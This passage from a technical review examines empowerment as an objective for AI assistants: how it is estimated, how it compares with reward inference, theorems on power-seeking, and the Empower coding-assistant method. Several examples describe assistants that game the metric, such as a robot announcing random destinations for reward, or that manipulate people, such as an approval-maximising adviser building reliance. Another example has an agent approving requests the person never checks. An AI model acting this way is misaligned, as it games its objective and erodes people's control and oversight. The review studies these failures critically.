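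In this example, the person controls which room they enter, through a later action. The error is more serious when they control nothing. The robot in the earlier wheelchair example pushes its occupant to one of eight rooms at random. If it announces the destination and the occupant turns their head that way, the head movement predicts the destination perfectly. Unless the state description includes the announcement, an estimate from observed behaviour gives the occupant 3 bits of effective empowerment, even though they have no control. The robot could earn a high reward by announcing its random choices.

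Information missing from the data can also hide a person's influence. Suppose a person adjusts a heater to cancel out draughts that the sensors don't record, and keeps the room at exactly 20 degrees. The heater setting varies but the temperature doesn't, so the mutual information between them is zero, even though the person fully controls the temperature. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in healthcare data, where a decision can look poor because the record lacks something the clinician saw.

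Simulated rollouts avoid this problem because the program chooses the simulated person's actions. It does affect estimators trained on observed actions, including ESR. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* describes ESR's representations as capturing which states the person may want to reach, given their current action. This helps an assistant serve the person's goals, but the estimate then mixes what the person wants with what their action causes.

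Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani, one of the inventors of empowerment, proposed a measure in 2008 that separates the two. They called it *information flow*. In its simplest form, it is

$$I(A\to S)=\sum_a p(a)\sum_s P(s\mid do(a))\,\log_2\frac{P(s\mid do(a))}{\sum_{a'}p(a')\,P(s\mid do(a'))}.$$

Here $do(a)$ means that someone sets the action to $a$ from outside, regardless of the person's goal. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) points out that replacing $do(a)$ with the observed $a$ turns the formula back into ordinary mutual information. For the glance, the formula gives 0 bits instead of 0.53.

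Computing this measure normally requires an experiment because, as *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) notes, causal effects are hard to detect without disturbing the cause. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) proposes a way to measure causal information flow without intervening, but leaves its extension to more general networks for later work. *Directed Information* (2026) shows that, for sequences of actions and outcomes, the average gap between observing and intervening equals the information flowing back from earlier outcomes to later actions. An assistant could subtract that part if its record contained everything that links earlier outcomes to later actions, but a hidden goal is by definition missing from the record.

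In shared control, the assistant could replace one command in twenty with a random one and estimate empowerment only from those moments. The random commands can't depend on the person's goal, so any link between them and later states must be caused by the commands. This takes some control away from the person. With two reliable options, it sends them to the wrong one 2.5 percent of the time, which lowers their empowerment from 1 bit to 0.83 if they can't correct the result. It also measures what the commands do, which may differ from what the person can do with their hands.

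An assistant can't randomise the movements of someone walking around a kitchen, but it could randomise its requests, such as whether it asks them to use the left or right cupboard. Adding the person's goal to the state description is a weaker remedy. It removes the false influence of the glance, but if the person always acts the same way for a given goal, their actions don't vary enough to estimate their real influence.

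### People who learn, defer or follow advice

Even an accurate model of the person becomes outdated. Suppose the person with the small buttons practises until their slip rate falls from 30 to 10 percent. The four-button panel now gives 1.37 bits and is the better choice. An assistant that still assumes 30 percent will keep taking them to the large buttons, so they get no practice on the small ones and the assistant collects no data that would correct its estimate.

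Following advice causes a different error, because the person carries out actions that someone else chose. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Adam Oberman models the share of a person's behaviour that follows an adviser's messages, $\varepsilon_t$, as something the messages themselves change:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1}=(1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t+\eta(m_t)\,(1-\varepsilon_t).$$

The number $\eta(m_t)$ measures how strongly message $m_t$ builds reliance, and $\delta$ measures how quickly reliance fades. Oberman's worked example uses $\eta=0.01$. At that value and with no fading, a fully independent person would follow advice half the time after 69 such messages.

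In the junction example, both doors work. Without advice, the person goes left nine times out of ten. The assistant tosses a coin to choose which door to recommend.

| Share of choices that follow the advice | Effective empowerment, advice not recorded | Effective empowerment, advice recorded in the state | Capacity from the person's own intention to the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 1 bit |
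| 50% | 0.88 bits | 0.64 bits | 0.19 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |

If the record leaves out the advice, the estimate rises as the person gives up control, because they still walk through the doors themselves and their route becomes more varied. Recording the advice exposes complete obedience, but partial obedience goes undetected and still scores higher than independence. The last column treats the share as fixed. A real person can stop listening, though they may not notice a reason to.

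Oberman measures the person's power by what they can guarantee no matter what the adviser says. He proves that more reliance never increases this guarantee, whatever the person's goal, if the adviser can recommend anything the person could do and the person's own fallback plan ignores the advice. The harm may not appear in short tests. In his example, an adviser that maximises approval can give a helpful answer or a slightly less popular one that builds reliance and earns more approval later. The adviser's best strategy never builds reliance in sessions of up to 15 rounds, but does in sessions of 16. The exact threshold depends on the numbers he chose, and he calls the reliance equation a caricature. It leaves out people who use advice to improve their own plans, and the loss of skills through disuse.

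Heitzig and Potham allow for adaptation by letting the modelled person respond to the robot's past actions, but not directly to its policy, which the person can't see. This works only if the state keeps enough history, and somebody still has to specify how people respond.

### Comparison with reward inference

One argument for empowerment was that it avoids modelling human behaviour, whereas reward inference needs a model of how a person's preferences produce their actions. The evidence is mixed on how much errors in that model matter.

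Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, when actions are continuous, a person can behave almost exactly as the model predicts and still lead the robot to infer a badly wrong reward. The proof needs a person whose biases fall on precisely the actions in the dataset, which they consider unlikely in practice. Under stronger assumptions, they prove that the average squared error in the reward's parameters is at most proportional to the error in the human model. The main assumption, strong log-concavity, means roughly that once an action becomes less attractive as a reward increases, it can't become more attractive again as the reward increases further.

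Their experiments support the optimistic result. In gridworlds, they simulated people who underestimated chance or were too short-sighted, and in Lunar Lander, people who misjudged the thrusters or were still learning. Small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. They then trained a policy to imitate 10 real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash early, and the inferred reward improved as the assumed model came closer to that policy. The Lunar Lander tests had only one unknown number, the position of the landing pad, and a single policy imitated all ten players, so the tests provide little evidence about complicated preferences or differences between people.

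Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which most real problems lack, and that the distance between parameters is a poor measure of error. A reward and its opposite are close together if both are small, but they rank every policy in opposite order. Skalse and Abate instead use a measure based on how rewards rank policies, and prove that no continuous model of behaviour guarantees a nearly correct reward after an arbitrarily small change in the observed behaviour. Tiny errors in the assumed discount rate or in the rules of the environment can also produce nearly unrelated rewards. These are worst cases over all possible rewards, and restricting the candidates might rule them out.

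Small errors can distort reward inference more than empowerment estimates because reward inference works backwards from behaviour. Someone with a very slight preference for tea behaves almost like someone with a very slight preference for coffee, so a small error can reverse the inferred preference. Calculating capacity works forwards from what each action does, and a small error there has a limited effect. For example, raising the assumed slip rate on the four-button panel from 30 to 31 percent lowers the estimate by 0.03 bits. If every estimate is within 0.05 bits of the truth, the situation with the highest estimate has at most 0.1 bits less capacity than the best one. This advantage covers only small errors. Ignoring slips, missing a hidden goal or recording advice as free choice can change an estimate by one bit or more.

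The two approaches also differ in which errors they tolerate. Reward inference often uses the *Boltzmann* model of choice, which Heitzig and Potham also use to represent human mistakes. In this model, a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. Skalse and Abate note that a wrong $\beta$ does no harm in this model if the person's policy is fully known. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the error only multiplies the reward by a constant, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. A wrong $\beta$ can still matter when data is limited, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that it can bias or weaken what the method learns.

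The assumed value of $\beta$ can reverse a ranking by goal attainment. In the earlier menu example, with $\beta=3$, four options give a person 1.6 bits of power and 100 options give 1.5. With $\beta=4$, four options give 1.8 bits and 100 give 3.7. An assistant that assumes $\beta=4$ for a person whose $\beta$ is 3 slightly overestimates how careful they are, and would therefore offer the 100-option menu even though the four-option menu gives them more power.

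Assuming the wrong type of mistake also harms reward inference. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming the Boltzmann model harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one gridworld, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. A robot that assumes they considered both concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the larger one.

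The closest parallel to being wrong about a person's abilities is in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021), where a robot is wrong about which options a person had. In one example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they never notice the cheaper ones, and the robot concludes that they like flashy packaging. In simulations that varied the person's options and the robot's beliefs about them, the median error did no harm, and the paper proves that harm and benefit cancel out on average for some kinds of error. In the worst kind, the robot wrongly believes that the best option was available and also overlooks some options that were available. It may then take the person's choice as the worst possible one and learn the opposite of what they want. Empowerment can't fail in quite this way, because estimating it doesn't involve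 inferring preferences from choices.

People who are still learning are hard for both approaches. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone improve. If the observer knows only that the person's average loss compared with the best action shrinks towards zero, it can learn which action is best by copying the person's latest action. But no method can guarantee that it will also learn how much the person values the alternatives. Such a guarantee requires a stronger assumption about how the person makes mistakes.

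### Checks before relying on an estimate

The slip rate is a good place to start because a tester can measure it by asking people to aim for a particular outcome and counting the misses. About 70 attempts are enough to distinguish a rate of 30 percent from 19 percent, the rate at which the ranking of the two panels reverses. The tester should then vary the assumed rate separately for each kind of action, because varying one overall rate would have missed this reversal. If the plausible range includes a rate at which the ranking of two situations reverses, the assistant should treat them as equal.

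The tester can also replace the whole human-action model and check which conclusions still hold. Candidates include equal action frequencies, recorded frequencies, a policy trained to imitate people, and a model of a person who makes Boltzmann mistakes. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* provides a useful example: it tests its method on four simulated people, from random to expert, using all four assumed values of $\beta$ for each person, so the tests cover every mismatch. A tester could do the same for assistants that write text. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses a pre-trained language model because it has no access to the true human policy, and a tester could swap in a different language model.

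These comparisons should cover the ranking of situations as well as the values. Swapping the top two of 100 situations changes what the assistant does but leaves the overall rank correlation above 0.999, so a better test is to take the situation each model ranks highest and score it under the other models. For example, a model without slips ranks the four-button panel highest, but under the model with the correct slips, that panel gives the person 0.36 bits less empowerment than the best choice.

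To check for hidden goals, the tester can add a button that does nothing and let people press it during a task. Any influence the estimator attributes to the button, beyond chance and any constant offset, comes from goals or knowledge missing from the record. Recording what people intend before they act, in at least a sample of cases, would show whether they are carrying out their own choices or the assistant's.

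The last check is to test the estimator on people whose data wasn't used to build it. As *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* notes, earlier work mostly pairs one assistant with one simulated user. The Lunar Lander experiments did include real players, but the copilots were still learning during the games. In a cleaner test, researchers would freeze the assistant, split the data by person instead of by moment, and report the result for the worst-served person as well as the average. After weeks of use, they should also measure what the same people can do with the assistant switched off.

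## When a higher estimate means the person gets more of what they want

Even a perfect estimate of a person's control is useful to an assistant only if more control helps the person get what they want. Researchers have given two arguments that it usually does, whatever the person's goal. Franzmeyer and colleagues rely on theorems about which actions are best for most possible goals. Myers and colleagues, in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, give an inequality linking effective empowerment to reward.

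### What "most goals" means

The first argument starts from *instrumental convergence*, the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals benefit from the same intermediate ones, such as staying alive and acquiring resources. Safety researchers usually cite it as a reason to fear powerful AI, but Franzmeyer and colleagues draw optimism about assistance from it. If almost everyone benefits from being able to reach many future states, an assistant can give people that ability without knowing what they want.

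The theorems come from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). A reward function gives each state a value, and those values can be shuffled among the states in every possible way. In the paper, one action is better than another for "most" reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its shuffled versions favour the first action as favour the second.

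Suppose a person has to choose between two passages and can't come back. The left passage leads to one room and the right passage to two, and the person cares only about the room they end up in. The values 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the rooms in six ways, and the best room is on the right in four of them. The best room can never be on the left in more assignments than on the right, because whenever it is on the left, swapping its value with that of a room on the right gives an assignment where the best room is on the right.

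"Most" can be weaker than it sounds, because ties count for neither side. If two rooms are worth 1 and the third is worth 0, only one of the three possible assignments favours the right, and the other two are ties. The right still counts as better for "most" reward functions because none of the assignments favours the left.

The theorem about forks like this one applies only if the larger side contains an exact copy of the smaller one, there is no third route to either side, and the person acts optimally. Having more states is not enough. A circuit of ten rooms that a person must keep walking round has more states than a single room where they can stay, but gives them no more choice. Franzmeyer and colleagues at one point summarise the result as if an optimal agent would always choose the side with more states, though they add that no single goal is guaranteed to favour that side. The theorem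 also concerns everything the person could do from then on, so it doesn't support a count that stops after a few steps, such as the one that led an assistant to block the corridor to the apple.

### Objections to counting goals

The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised these theorems in two papers. He argues against the claim that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity, so not all of his objections apply to assistance. For example, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) distinguishes what would help an agent reach a goal from what the agent will actually pursue. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it. The argument for assistance only needs options to be useful to the person.

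His other objections do apply, including one based on a thought experiment called Dreamland. In the original theorems, an agent tends to avoid shutdown because it is a single state with no way out. Thorstad replaces that state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, which the agent can move between but never leave. If the network is big enough, the same theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. A sensible agent would see that the states are nearly identical and treat them as one, but then we can no longer predict what the agent will do from the number of states.

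An assistant faces the same problem. Suppose it can take a person either to a home with four rooms or to a warehouse with 100 identical storerooms, and the person will have to stay there. If every room gets a different value at random, the best room is in the warehouse 96 percent of the time. To avoid concluding that the warehouse is better, the assistant has to know which differences between rooms matter to the person, which is part of what it was supposed to be able to help without knowing.

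Thorstad also objects that we can learn little about an actual agent by shuffling its values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a possible set of values, but not one he could easily have had. Adding blackmail and murder to the list produces many more shuffled versions that favour crime, without making him any more likely to commit a crime. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some versions may be more likely than others. In the example with two passages, if the left-hand room is the person's bedroom and they want to go there 60 percent of the time, the left passage is the better choice even though the right one offers more options.

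*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) cites a result by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that is more encouraging for assistance. Gallow finds that if we assume little about how an agent was designed, only a few tendencies hold in general, and one of them is keeping options open. But Thorstad also reports Gallow's warning that a tendency to keep options open differs from a tendency to maximise the chance that they stay open. An assistant that maximises an estimate of control goes well beyond preserving options.

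The safest cases don't require the theorem. If opening a door lets a person reach more rooms, uses up nothing and removes no other options, a person who chooses well can't be worse off. The theorem matters only when the assistant has to remove some of the person's options to add others, which is also when counting all goals equally is hardest to justify.

### An inequality between empowerment and reward

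The second argument is Theorem 3.1 of Myers and colleagues, which they believe is the first formal link between maximising empowerment and maximising reward. For a sufficiently long horizon, it states that

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_{\gamma}(\pi_H,\pi_R)}\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{e}\;\mathcal{J}^{\gamma}_{\pi_R}(\pi_H).$$

On the left, $\mathcal{E}_{\gamma}$ is effective empowerment, defined earlier, in nats. On the right, $\mathcal{J}$ is the person's average reward, which is their expected total discounted reward averaged over possible goals and starting states, and it lies between 0 and 1. The number $e$ is about 2.718. The parameter $\beta$ comes from the Boltzmann model of choice, which the theorem applies to the total reward the person can expect after each action, and a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. A "sufficiently long horizon" means a discount factor $\gamma$ close enough to 1. The theorem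 gives no threshold, and the assistants in the experiments used 0.9.

The theorem makes two assumptions:

- **Goals are spread uniformly over states.** Each goal divides one unit of value among all the states, and every way of dividing it is equally likely. (The paper's printed formula for this scaling would let total reward fall without limit, so the calculations here use the range from 0 to 1 that it states elsewhere.)
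- **Every state is reachable.** For some pair of policies, the person has a chance of getting from the starting state to every other state.

If $\beta=2$ and effective empowerment is 0.25 nats, the person's average reward must be at least $(2.718/2)\times\sqrt{0.25}$, or 0.68.

This is only a lower bound, and raising it doesn't necessarily raise the reward. If an assistant increases effective empowerment from 0.04 to 0.16 nats, the bound rises from 0.27 to 0.54, but the reward could still fall from 0.9 to 0.6. The bound is also lower for people who choose more carefully. With $\beta=4$, an effective empowerment of 0.25 nats guarantees a reward of only 0.34.

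The first assumption also limits how high the reward can be. With $n$ states, even a person who could always stay in their favourite one would average only

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1n\right).$$

That is 0.61 for three states and 0.05 for 100, so the 0.68 in the example is possible only in a world with fewer than three states. With 100 states and $\beta=2$, the inequality can hold only if effective empowerment is at most 0.0015 nats.

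### Testing the proof

The proof has four steps:

1. It replaces the sum of information over time with the information that a sequence of the person's actions carries about a state in the far future.
2. It argues that a state far enough ahead no longer depends on what the person did at the start. Their actions can then predict it only by revealing their goal, so the information is no greater than what the actions reveal about the goal.
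3. It limits what the actions can reveal, because a Boltzmann person acts partly at random. For one choice among $k$ options worth between 0 and 1, the entropy of the action is at least $\ln k-(\beta/e)^2$.
4. It applies this limit to whole sequences of actions and multiplies it by the square of the average reward, which gives the inequality.

The second step changes what the theorem is about. An assistant is supposed to increase the effect of a person's actions, but in this limit the actions have no effect and only reveal information about the person's goal. The glance in the earlier example gave the same kind of information, since it predicted where a person would go without causing them to go there.

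The step also needs a stronger assumption than the paper states. The paper requires only that every state is reachable from the start, but early actions stop mattering only if the person can undo them. For example, suppose the person starts at a junction with two rooms that nobody can leave. (The assistant could also keep them waiting at the junction, so every state is reachable.) If the assistant lets them choose immediately, and they are equally likely to want either room, they stay in the room they choose forever. Effective empowerment then approaches 0.693 nats as the horizon grows. With $\beta=2$, the theorem would require an average reward of at least 1.13, but the maximum is 1, so the theorem is false as stated.

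Assuming that people can undo every action removes this counterexample, but the theorem then guarantees little. With $\gamma=0.999$, the horizon is about 1,000 steps, so a wrong turn that wastes two steps loses at most 0.002 of the total reward. A person with $\beta=2$ would then take the right turn only 50.1 percent of the time. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, their actions stop revealing anything about their goal and effective empowerment falls to zero, so the inequality still holds but the lower bound it guarantees is also zero.

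The third step is correct for a single choice, which can reveal at most 0.54 nats about a person's goal when $\beta=2$. But the proof applies it incorrectly to sequences, counting 20 possible outcomes for ten choices between two actions when there are 1,024. Correcting the count isn't enough, because the person makes a new Boltzmann choice at every step and each one can reveal more. Suppose a person makes three two-way choices in a row, and only one of the eight possible sequences leads to what they want. With $\beta=2$, their actions reveal 0.67 nats on average, which is above the limit for a single choice.

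The fourth step has another error that affects even single choices. The entropy limit depends on the gap between the best and worst options, but the proof replaces this gap with the person's average reward. Suppose a person is equally likely to want either of two doors, and getting the one they want is worth 1. With $\beta=1$, their choice reveals 0.111 nats about which door they want, which exceeds the proof's maximum of 0.072. Reward enters the inequality only through this replacement, so without it the proof doesn't link empowerment to reward.

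A weaker result still holds for single choices. If the gap between the best and worst options is $w$ for every possible goal, the choice reveals at most $(\beta w/e)^2$ nats about the goal. With $\beta=2$, a choice that reveals 0.25 nats must have a gap of at least 0.68. Such a choice matters a great deal to the person, but that doesn't mean they are doing well. This doesn't change the gridworld and Overcooked results, which didn't depend on the theorem.

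### When more options don't help

Myers and colleagues say that the main risk of maximising empowerment is that it may conflict with the person's goals. They give the example of a family that decides to have a child. The family will have far fewer choices about where to go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children for that reason.

Careers are a less clear-cut case. A student who could enter any of eight professions has 3 bits of choice, and starting to train for one may reduce this to zero for several years. An assistant with a short horizon would have a reason to delay the decision. With a longer horizon, it might favour training, because a qualified doctor can do many things that an undecided student can't.

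A longer horizon doesn't help with promises, which are valuable because they remove options. If someone has promised to collect a friend from hospital, an assistant that keeps their afternoon free for other plans makes them less reliable. More generally, people have to give up options to get what they want. An assistant rewarded for every moment those options stay open has a reason to postpone the decision, much as the Lunar Lander copilot had a reason to hover.

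People also sometimes want a task done for them. Du and colleagues describe a person whose way down a hallway is blocked by heavy objects. A robot could clear a path, which lets the person get there themselves, or it could carry the person. The researchers say either could be right, depending on context. Their method favours clearing the path, but someone with an injured leg might prefer to be carried.

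Whether empowerment can take account of this depends on what counts as an action. A robot that carries a person wherever they ask gives them a great deal of control if requests count as actions, but being carried looks like a loss of control if the model includes only physical movements. In either case, help that arrives without a request does not increase empowerment. An assistant that brings someone coffee every morning, whatever they do, adds nothing to their influence, even if they want the coffee.

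A person can also have control they can't use. Imagine ten switches connected to a machine that uses a fixed code to turn each of their 1,024 combined settings into a different outcome. Empowerment is 10 bits, but a person who doesn't know the code has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting the outcome they want. Two clearly labelled buttons would give them only 1 bit of empowerment but would be far more useful.

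### How proponents respond

Proponents of empowerment as an objective for advanced AI argue that many supposed counterexamples are trade-offs between present and future control. A fence at the top of the stairs limits where a child can go, but a serious fall would limit them much more. Avoiding an addictive drug gives up one option to protect many others. This is a good answer to objections that consider only the next few moments. However, the drug example requires a model of human weakness, because a person who always chose well would lose nothing by having the drug available. An assistant that needs such a model loses part of its advantage over one that infers goals.

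Their main argument is that the best long-term plans for very different goals begin in much the same way, with health, knowledge and wealth. People's values also change, so an AI that acted for decades on a detailed guess about them could do lasting harm. Control would remain useful to them even if the guess were wrong. This is a strong argument for protecting people's ability to change their minds, but a weaker one for always increasing their options, because plans must eventually diverge for people to achieve their different goals.

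Some proponents accept this. They say empowerment represents only the long-term part of what people want, and an AI would have to model short-term desires separately, which they expect to be easier. But this division doesn't fit the case of the child, because parents make that choice for the long term and don't value the child as a means to having more options later.

### Combining empowerment with goal inference

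An assistant could use both methods. Du and colleagues suggest relying on empowerment where inferring the goal is too difficult, or where helping with the wrong goal would be too risky. Franzmeyer and colleagues similarly propose using choice to supplement ordinary rewards. The Lunar Lander copilot with the variance bonus already combined the two methods.

The example with two passages shows how an assistant might decide which method to follow. Suppose it can open only one of them, and its goal inference gives a 60 percent chance that the person wants the room on the left. Let $u$ be the probability that this inference is worthless, in which case all three rooms are equally likely. The chances of opening the right passage for the person are

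$$\text{left: } 0.6(1-u)+\frac{u}{3},\qquad \text{right: } 0.4(1-u)+\frac{2u}{3}.$$

The two are equal at $u=0.375$. The assistant should follow its inference if it thinks the probability that the inference is worthless is below this, and otherwise open the passage with more rooms. This rule doesn't need a separate empowerment bonus, because the value of extra options comes from uncertainty about the goal. But it depends on a reasonable estimate of $u$, which is hard to get when the assistant doesn't know which goals its list is missing.

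Adding an empowerment bonus to inferred reward avoids estimating $u$, but somebody has to choose the weight of the bonus. If the weight is too high, the assistant will again discourage commitments. A designer could instead use empowerment as a limit on the assistant's behaviour. The assistant would pursue the inferred goal but avoid actions that take away the person's options, unless the person asked for them. It would have no reason to interfere with a family's decision to have a child, because the loss of options would come from the family's choice. It would still avoid pushing a heavy block onto a square the person might want to reach.

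## Estimating empowerment for assistants that write text and code

A coding assistant that offers to continue a program has to decide where to stop. If it stops too early, the person has to type predictable text, and if it continues too long, it makes choices the person wanted to make. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, by Evan Ellis and colleagues (October 2025; ICML 2026), introduces Empower, a method that uses an estimate of empowerment to choose the stopping point. The method needs only a collection of finished programs, without a simulator or ratings.

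### Writing up to the next decision

A language model splits text into *tokens* (words, parts of words and symbols) and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Empower uses these probabilities to build training examples:

1. It takes a program from the collection and cuts it at a random point.
2. A language model works out how likely each of the following tokens was, given everything before it.
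3. Starting from the cut, Empower keeps the longest stretch of the program whose negative log-likelihood stays below a threshold $\eta$.
4. It trains the assistant to write that stretch and then stop.

If $\ell_{1:n}$ is the text before the cut and $\hat\pi$ is the language model's probability, the number of tokens kept is

$$i^{*}=\max\{i:\,-\log_2\hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i}\mid\ell_{1:n})<\eta\}.$$

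This is the same as keeping the longest stretch whose probability is above $2^{-\eta}$. Suppose a program contains these two lines, and the cut falls after `for i`:

```python
for i in range(n):
    if scores[i] > best:
```

With invented but plausible probabilities, the calculation runs as follows.

| Next in the program | Probability | Probability of the stretch so far | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
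| `in` | 99% | 99% | 0.01 bits |
| `range` | 95% | 94% | 0.09 bits |
| `(` | 99% | 93% | 0.10 bits |
| `n` | 91% | 85% | 0.24 bits |
| `):` | 98% | 83% | 0.27 bits |
| new line and indent | 99% | 82% | 0.28 bits |
| `if` | 35% | 29% | 1.80 bits |
| `scores` | 50% | 14% | 2.80 bits |
| `[i]` (three tokens) | 90% | 13% | 2.95 bits |
| `>` | 40% | 5% | 4.27 bits |

With a threshold of 0.32, the assistant learns to finish the first line and hand over just before `if`, where the person decides what the loop will do. With a threshold of 4, it learns to also write `if scores[i]` and hand over before the comparison operator.

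Ellis and colleagues used a threshold of 0.32 bits with simulated programmers and 4 bits with real people, because people in a pilot study tended to prefer the higher setting. The lower threshold keeps only stretches with a probability above 80 percent, while the higher one keeps any above 1 in 16. An assistant trained with the higher threshold can write past three even two-way choices, which total 3 bits, so it doesn't always stop at the next real decision.

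### Why predictable text scores low

The link to empowerment goes through effective empowerment, the information that a person's actual behaviour carries about the future. Here the action $X$ is the text the person writes next, and the outcome $\ell^{+}$ is the text that results:

$$I(X;\ell^{+}\mid\ell_{1:n})=H(X\mid\ell_{1:n})-H(X\mid\ell^{+},\ell_{1:n})\le H(X\mid\ell_{1:n}).$$

The inequality holds because the subtracted entropy can't be negative. If the person's next words are easy to predict, their entropy is low, so they can't carry much information about anything. Ellis and colleagues conclude that the person loses little by letting the assistant write those words. They then estimate the entropy from a single continuation as $-\log\hat\pi$ of the text that actually came next.

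The language model therefore serves as the human-action model. In the experiments it was an untrained copy of the assistant, and it saw only the program so far, not the problem the program was meant to solve. Even if the model predicts the person poorly, the score averaged over what the person really writes is still an upper bound on the true entropy, because it equals that entropy plus the divergence between the person's habits and the model's predictions. A larger divergence makes the bound looser. For example, if someone always counts backwards through lists, the model will give this a low probability every time, and the assistant will hand over control where that person had nothing to decide.

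Relying on one continuation is riskier, because the bound holds only on average. Suppose a person picks one of two options nine times out of ten. The entropy of the choice is 0.47 bits, but the usual option scores 0.15 and the rare one 3.32. With a threshold of 0.32, the assistant should stop, because the entropy is above the threshold. But it can learn to write the usual option from nine examples in ten, and learns to stop only from the tenth. Effective empowerment had the same problem in the example of the creature of habit.

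The derivation also sets the discount factor to zero, so only the next state counts. That state is the program text, including what the person has just typed, so anyone who sees it knows what they typed. The subtracted entropy is therefore zero, and effective empowerment equals the entropy of the person's next words, which is Franzmeyer and colleagues' immediate choice. A longer horizon would change nothing as long as nobody deletes text, because every later version of the program contains the earlier one.

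As a result, unpredictable text gets a high score whatever its effect. If a programmer is equally likely to call a variable `total`, `acc`, `result` or `running`, the name scores 2 bits, even though the program runs the same way with any of them. If programmers write `<` in some position 95 percent of the time and `<=` otherwise, `<` scores only 0.07 bits. The assistant will therefore tend to write `<` itself, even where the choice determines whether the program works. Measuring the outcome by what the program does when run would fix both problems, but it would require running many alternative programs.

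This matters more for the extensions that Ellis and colleagues propose, which include writing assistance and agents that act for a person when the person's next action is predictable. For example, a person might review an agent's requests to catch the 1 percent that should be refused, and approve the other 99 percent. Each approval scores 0.014 bits, so a threshold of 0.32 would let the assistant grant 22 requests in a row without the person checking them.

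### Simulated programmers

Ellis and colleagues first tested Empower on LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated set of competitive programming problems, with the language model Gemma-3-27B simulating the programmer. At each turn, the assistant suggested some code, and the simulated programmer accepted or rejected it and then wrote up to 10 tokens. Each problem was limited to 50 turns. The table shows Pass@1, the share of problems for which the finished program passed every test, for three assistant models. The last column shows how often the programmer accepted the first model's suggestions.

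| How the assistant was prepared | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Accepted, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empower | 17.6% | 17.8% | 17.0% | 67.0% |
| No training | 6.4% | 9.2% | 8.6% | 38.3% |
| No training, cut off after 10 tokens | 6.4% | 9.0% | 6.2% | 64.9% |
| Trained to write the next 10 tokens | 6.2% | 10.1% | 10.1% | 26.8% |
| Trained to write the next 20 tokens | 7.0% | 8.6% | 8.8% | 23.1% |

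The standard errors for Pass@1 are between 1.1 and 1.8 points, so Empower's lead is much larger than chance would explain. The size of the lead is less certain. The project page reports an average gain of 192 percent over a supervised baseline, but the scores above give a gain of 117 percent over training on the next 20 tokens, and the ICML abstract doesn't include the 192 percent figure.

Shorter suggestions alone don't explain Empower's lead. Cutting the untrained Llama assistant off after 10 tokens raised acceptance almost to Empower's level but didn't change the pass rate. In a second set of tests, Llama-3.3-70B played the programmer. It accepted the 10-token suggestions more often than Empower's but solved fewer problems with them. With the Llama assistant, it solved 15.6 percent, against 28.2 percent with Empower. With Qwen3-8B as the assistant, the difference was small enough (19.8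 against 21.8 percent) that it could easily be chance. In the same tests, assistants trained on stretches of random length, from 1 to 30 tokens, did worse than Empower with all three models.

Surer suggestions are harder to rule out as an explanation, because Empower's estimate of empowerment only measures how sure the language model is. An engineer who had never heard of empowerment could have arrived at the same rule by telling an assistant to stop when it became unsure. None of the baselines uses a confidence-based stopping rule justified in some other way, so the results support the rule without showing that the theory behind it is right. One useful baseline would be an untrained assistant that stops when its own running total reaches the threshold. Another would stop where a different continuation would change what the program does.

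The simulation also favoured cautious assistants. The simulated programmer could not change code it had already written, so accepting one wrong suggestion could ruin a program that a real person would have repaired. It was also told not to reject suggestions for being minor or short. The scores don't include the programmer working alone, so they rank the assistants but don't show whether any of them helped.

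The method is meant to learn from text that people wrote, but Gemma wrote the training programs by attempting each of 4,138 problems from the competition site Codeforces. Ellis and colleagues kept both its right and wrong answers. When Llama-3.3-70B played the programmer instead of Gemma, it also wrote the training programs. Each assistant therefore learned from the same model it later helped, which is the easiest case for any estimate that depends on a person's habits.

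Ellis and colleagues also combined success with effort, in a score that gives nothing for a failed program and

$$0.999^{\,0.1\times\text{tokens read}\,+\,0.5\times\text{tokens written}}$$

for a correct one. Someone who reads 400 suggested tokens and writes 200 of their own scores 0.87. Empower led on this score too, at 0.150 with the Llama assistant against 0.057 for the 10-token cut-off. Dividing by the pass rates gives the average for correct programs alone, which is 0.85 for Empower and 0.89 for the cut-off. So the lead came from solving more problems, not from saving work on each one, although the extra problems may have needed longer programs.

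### Eighteen people and two assistants

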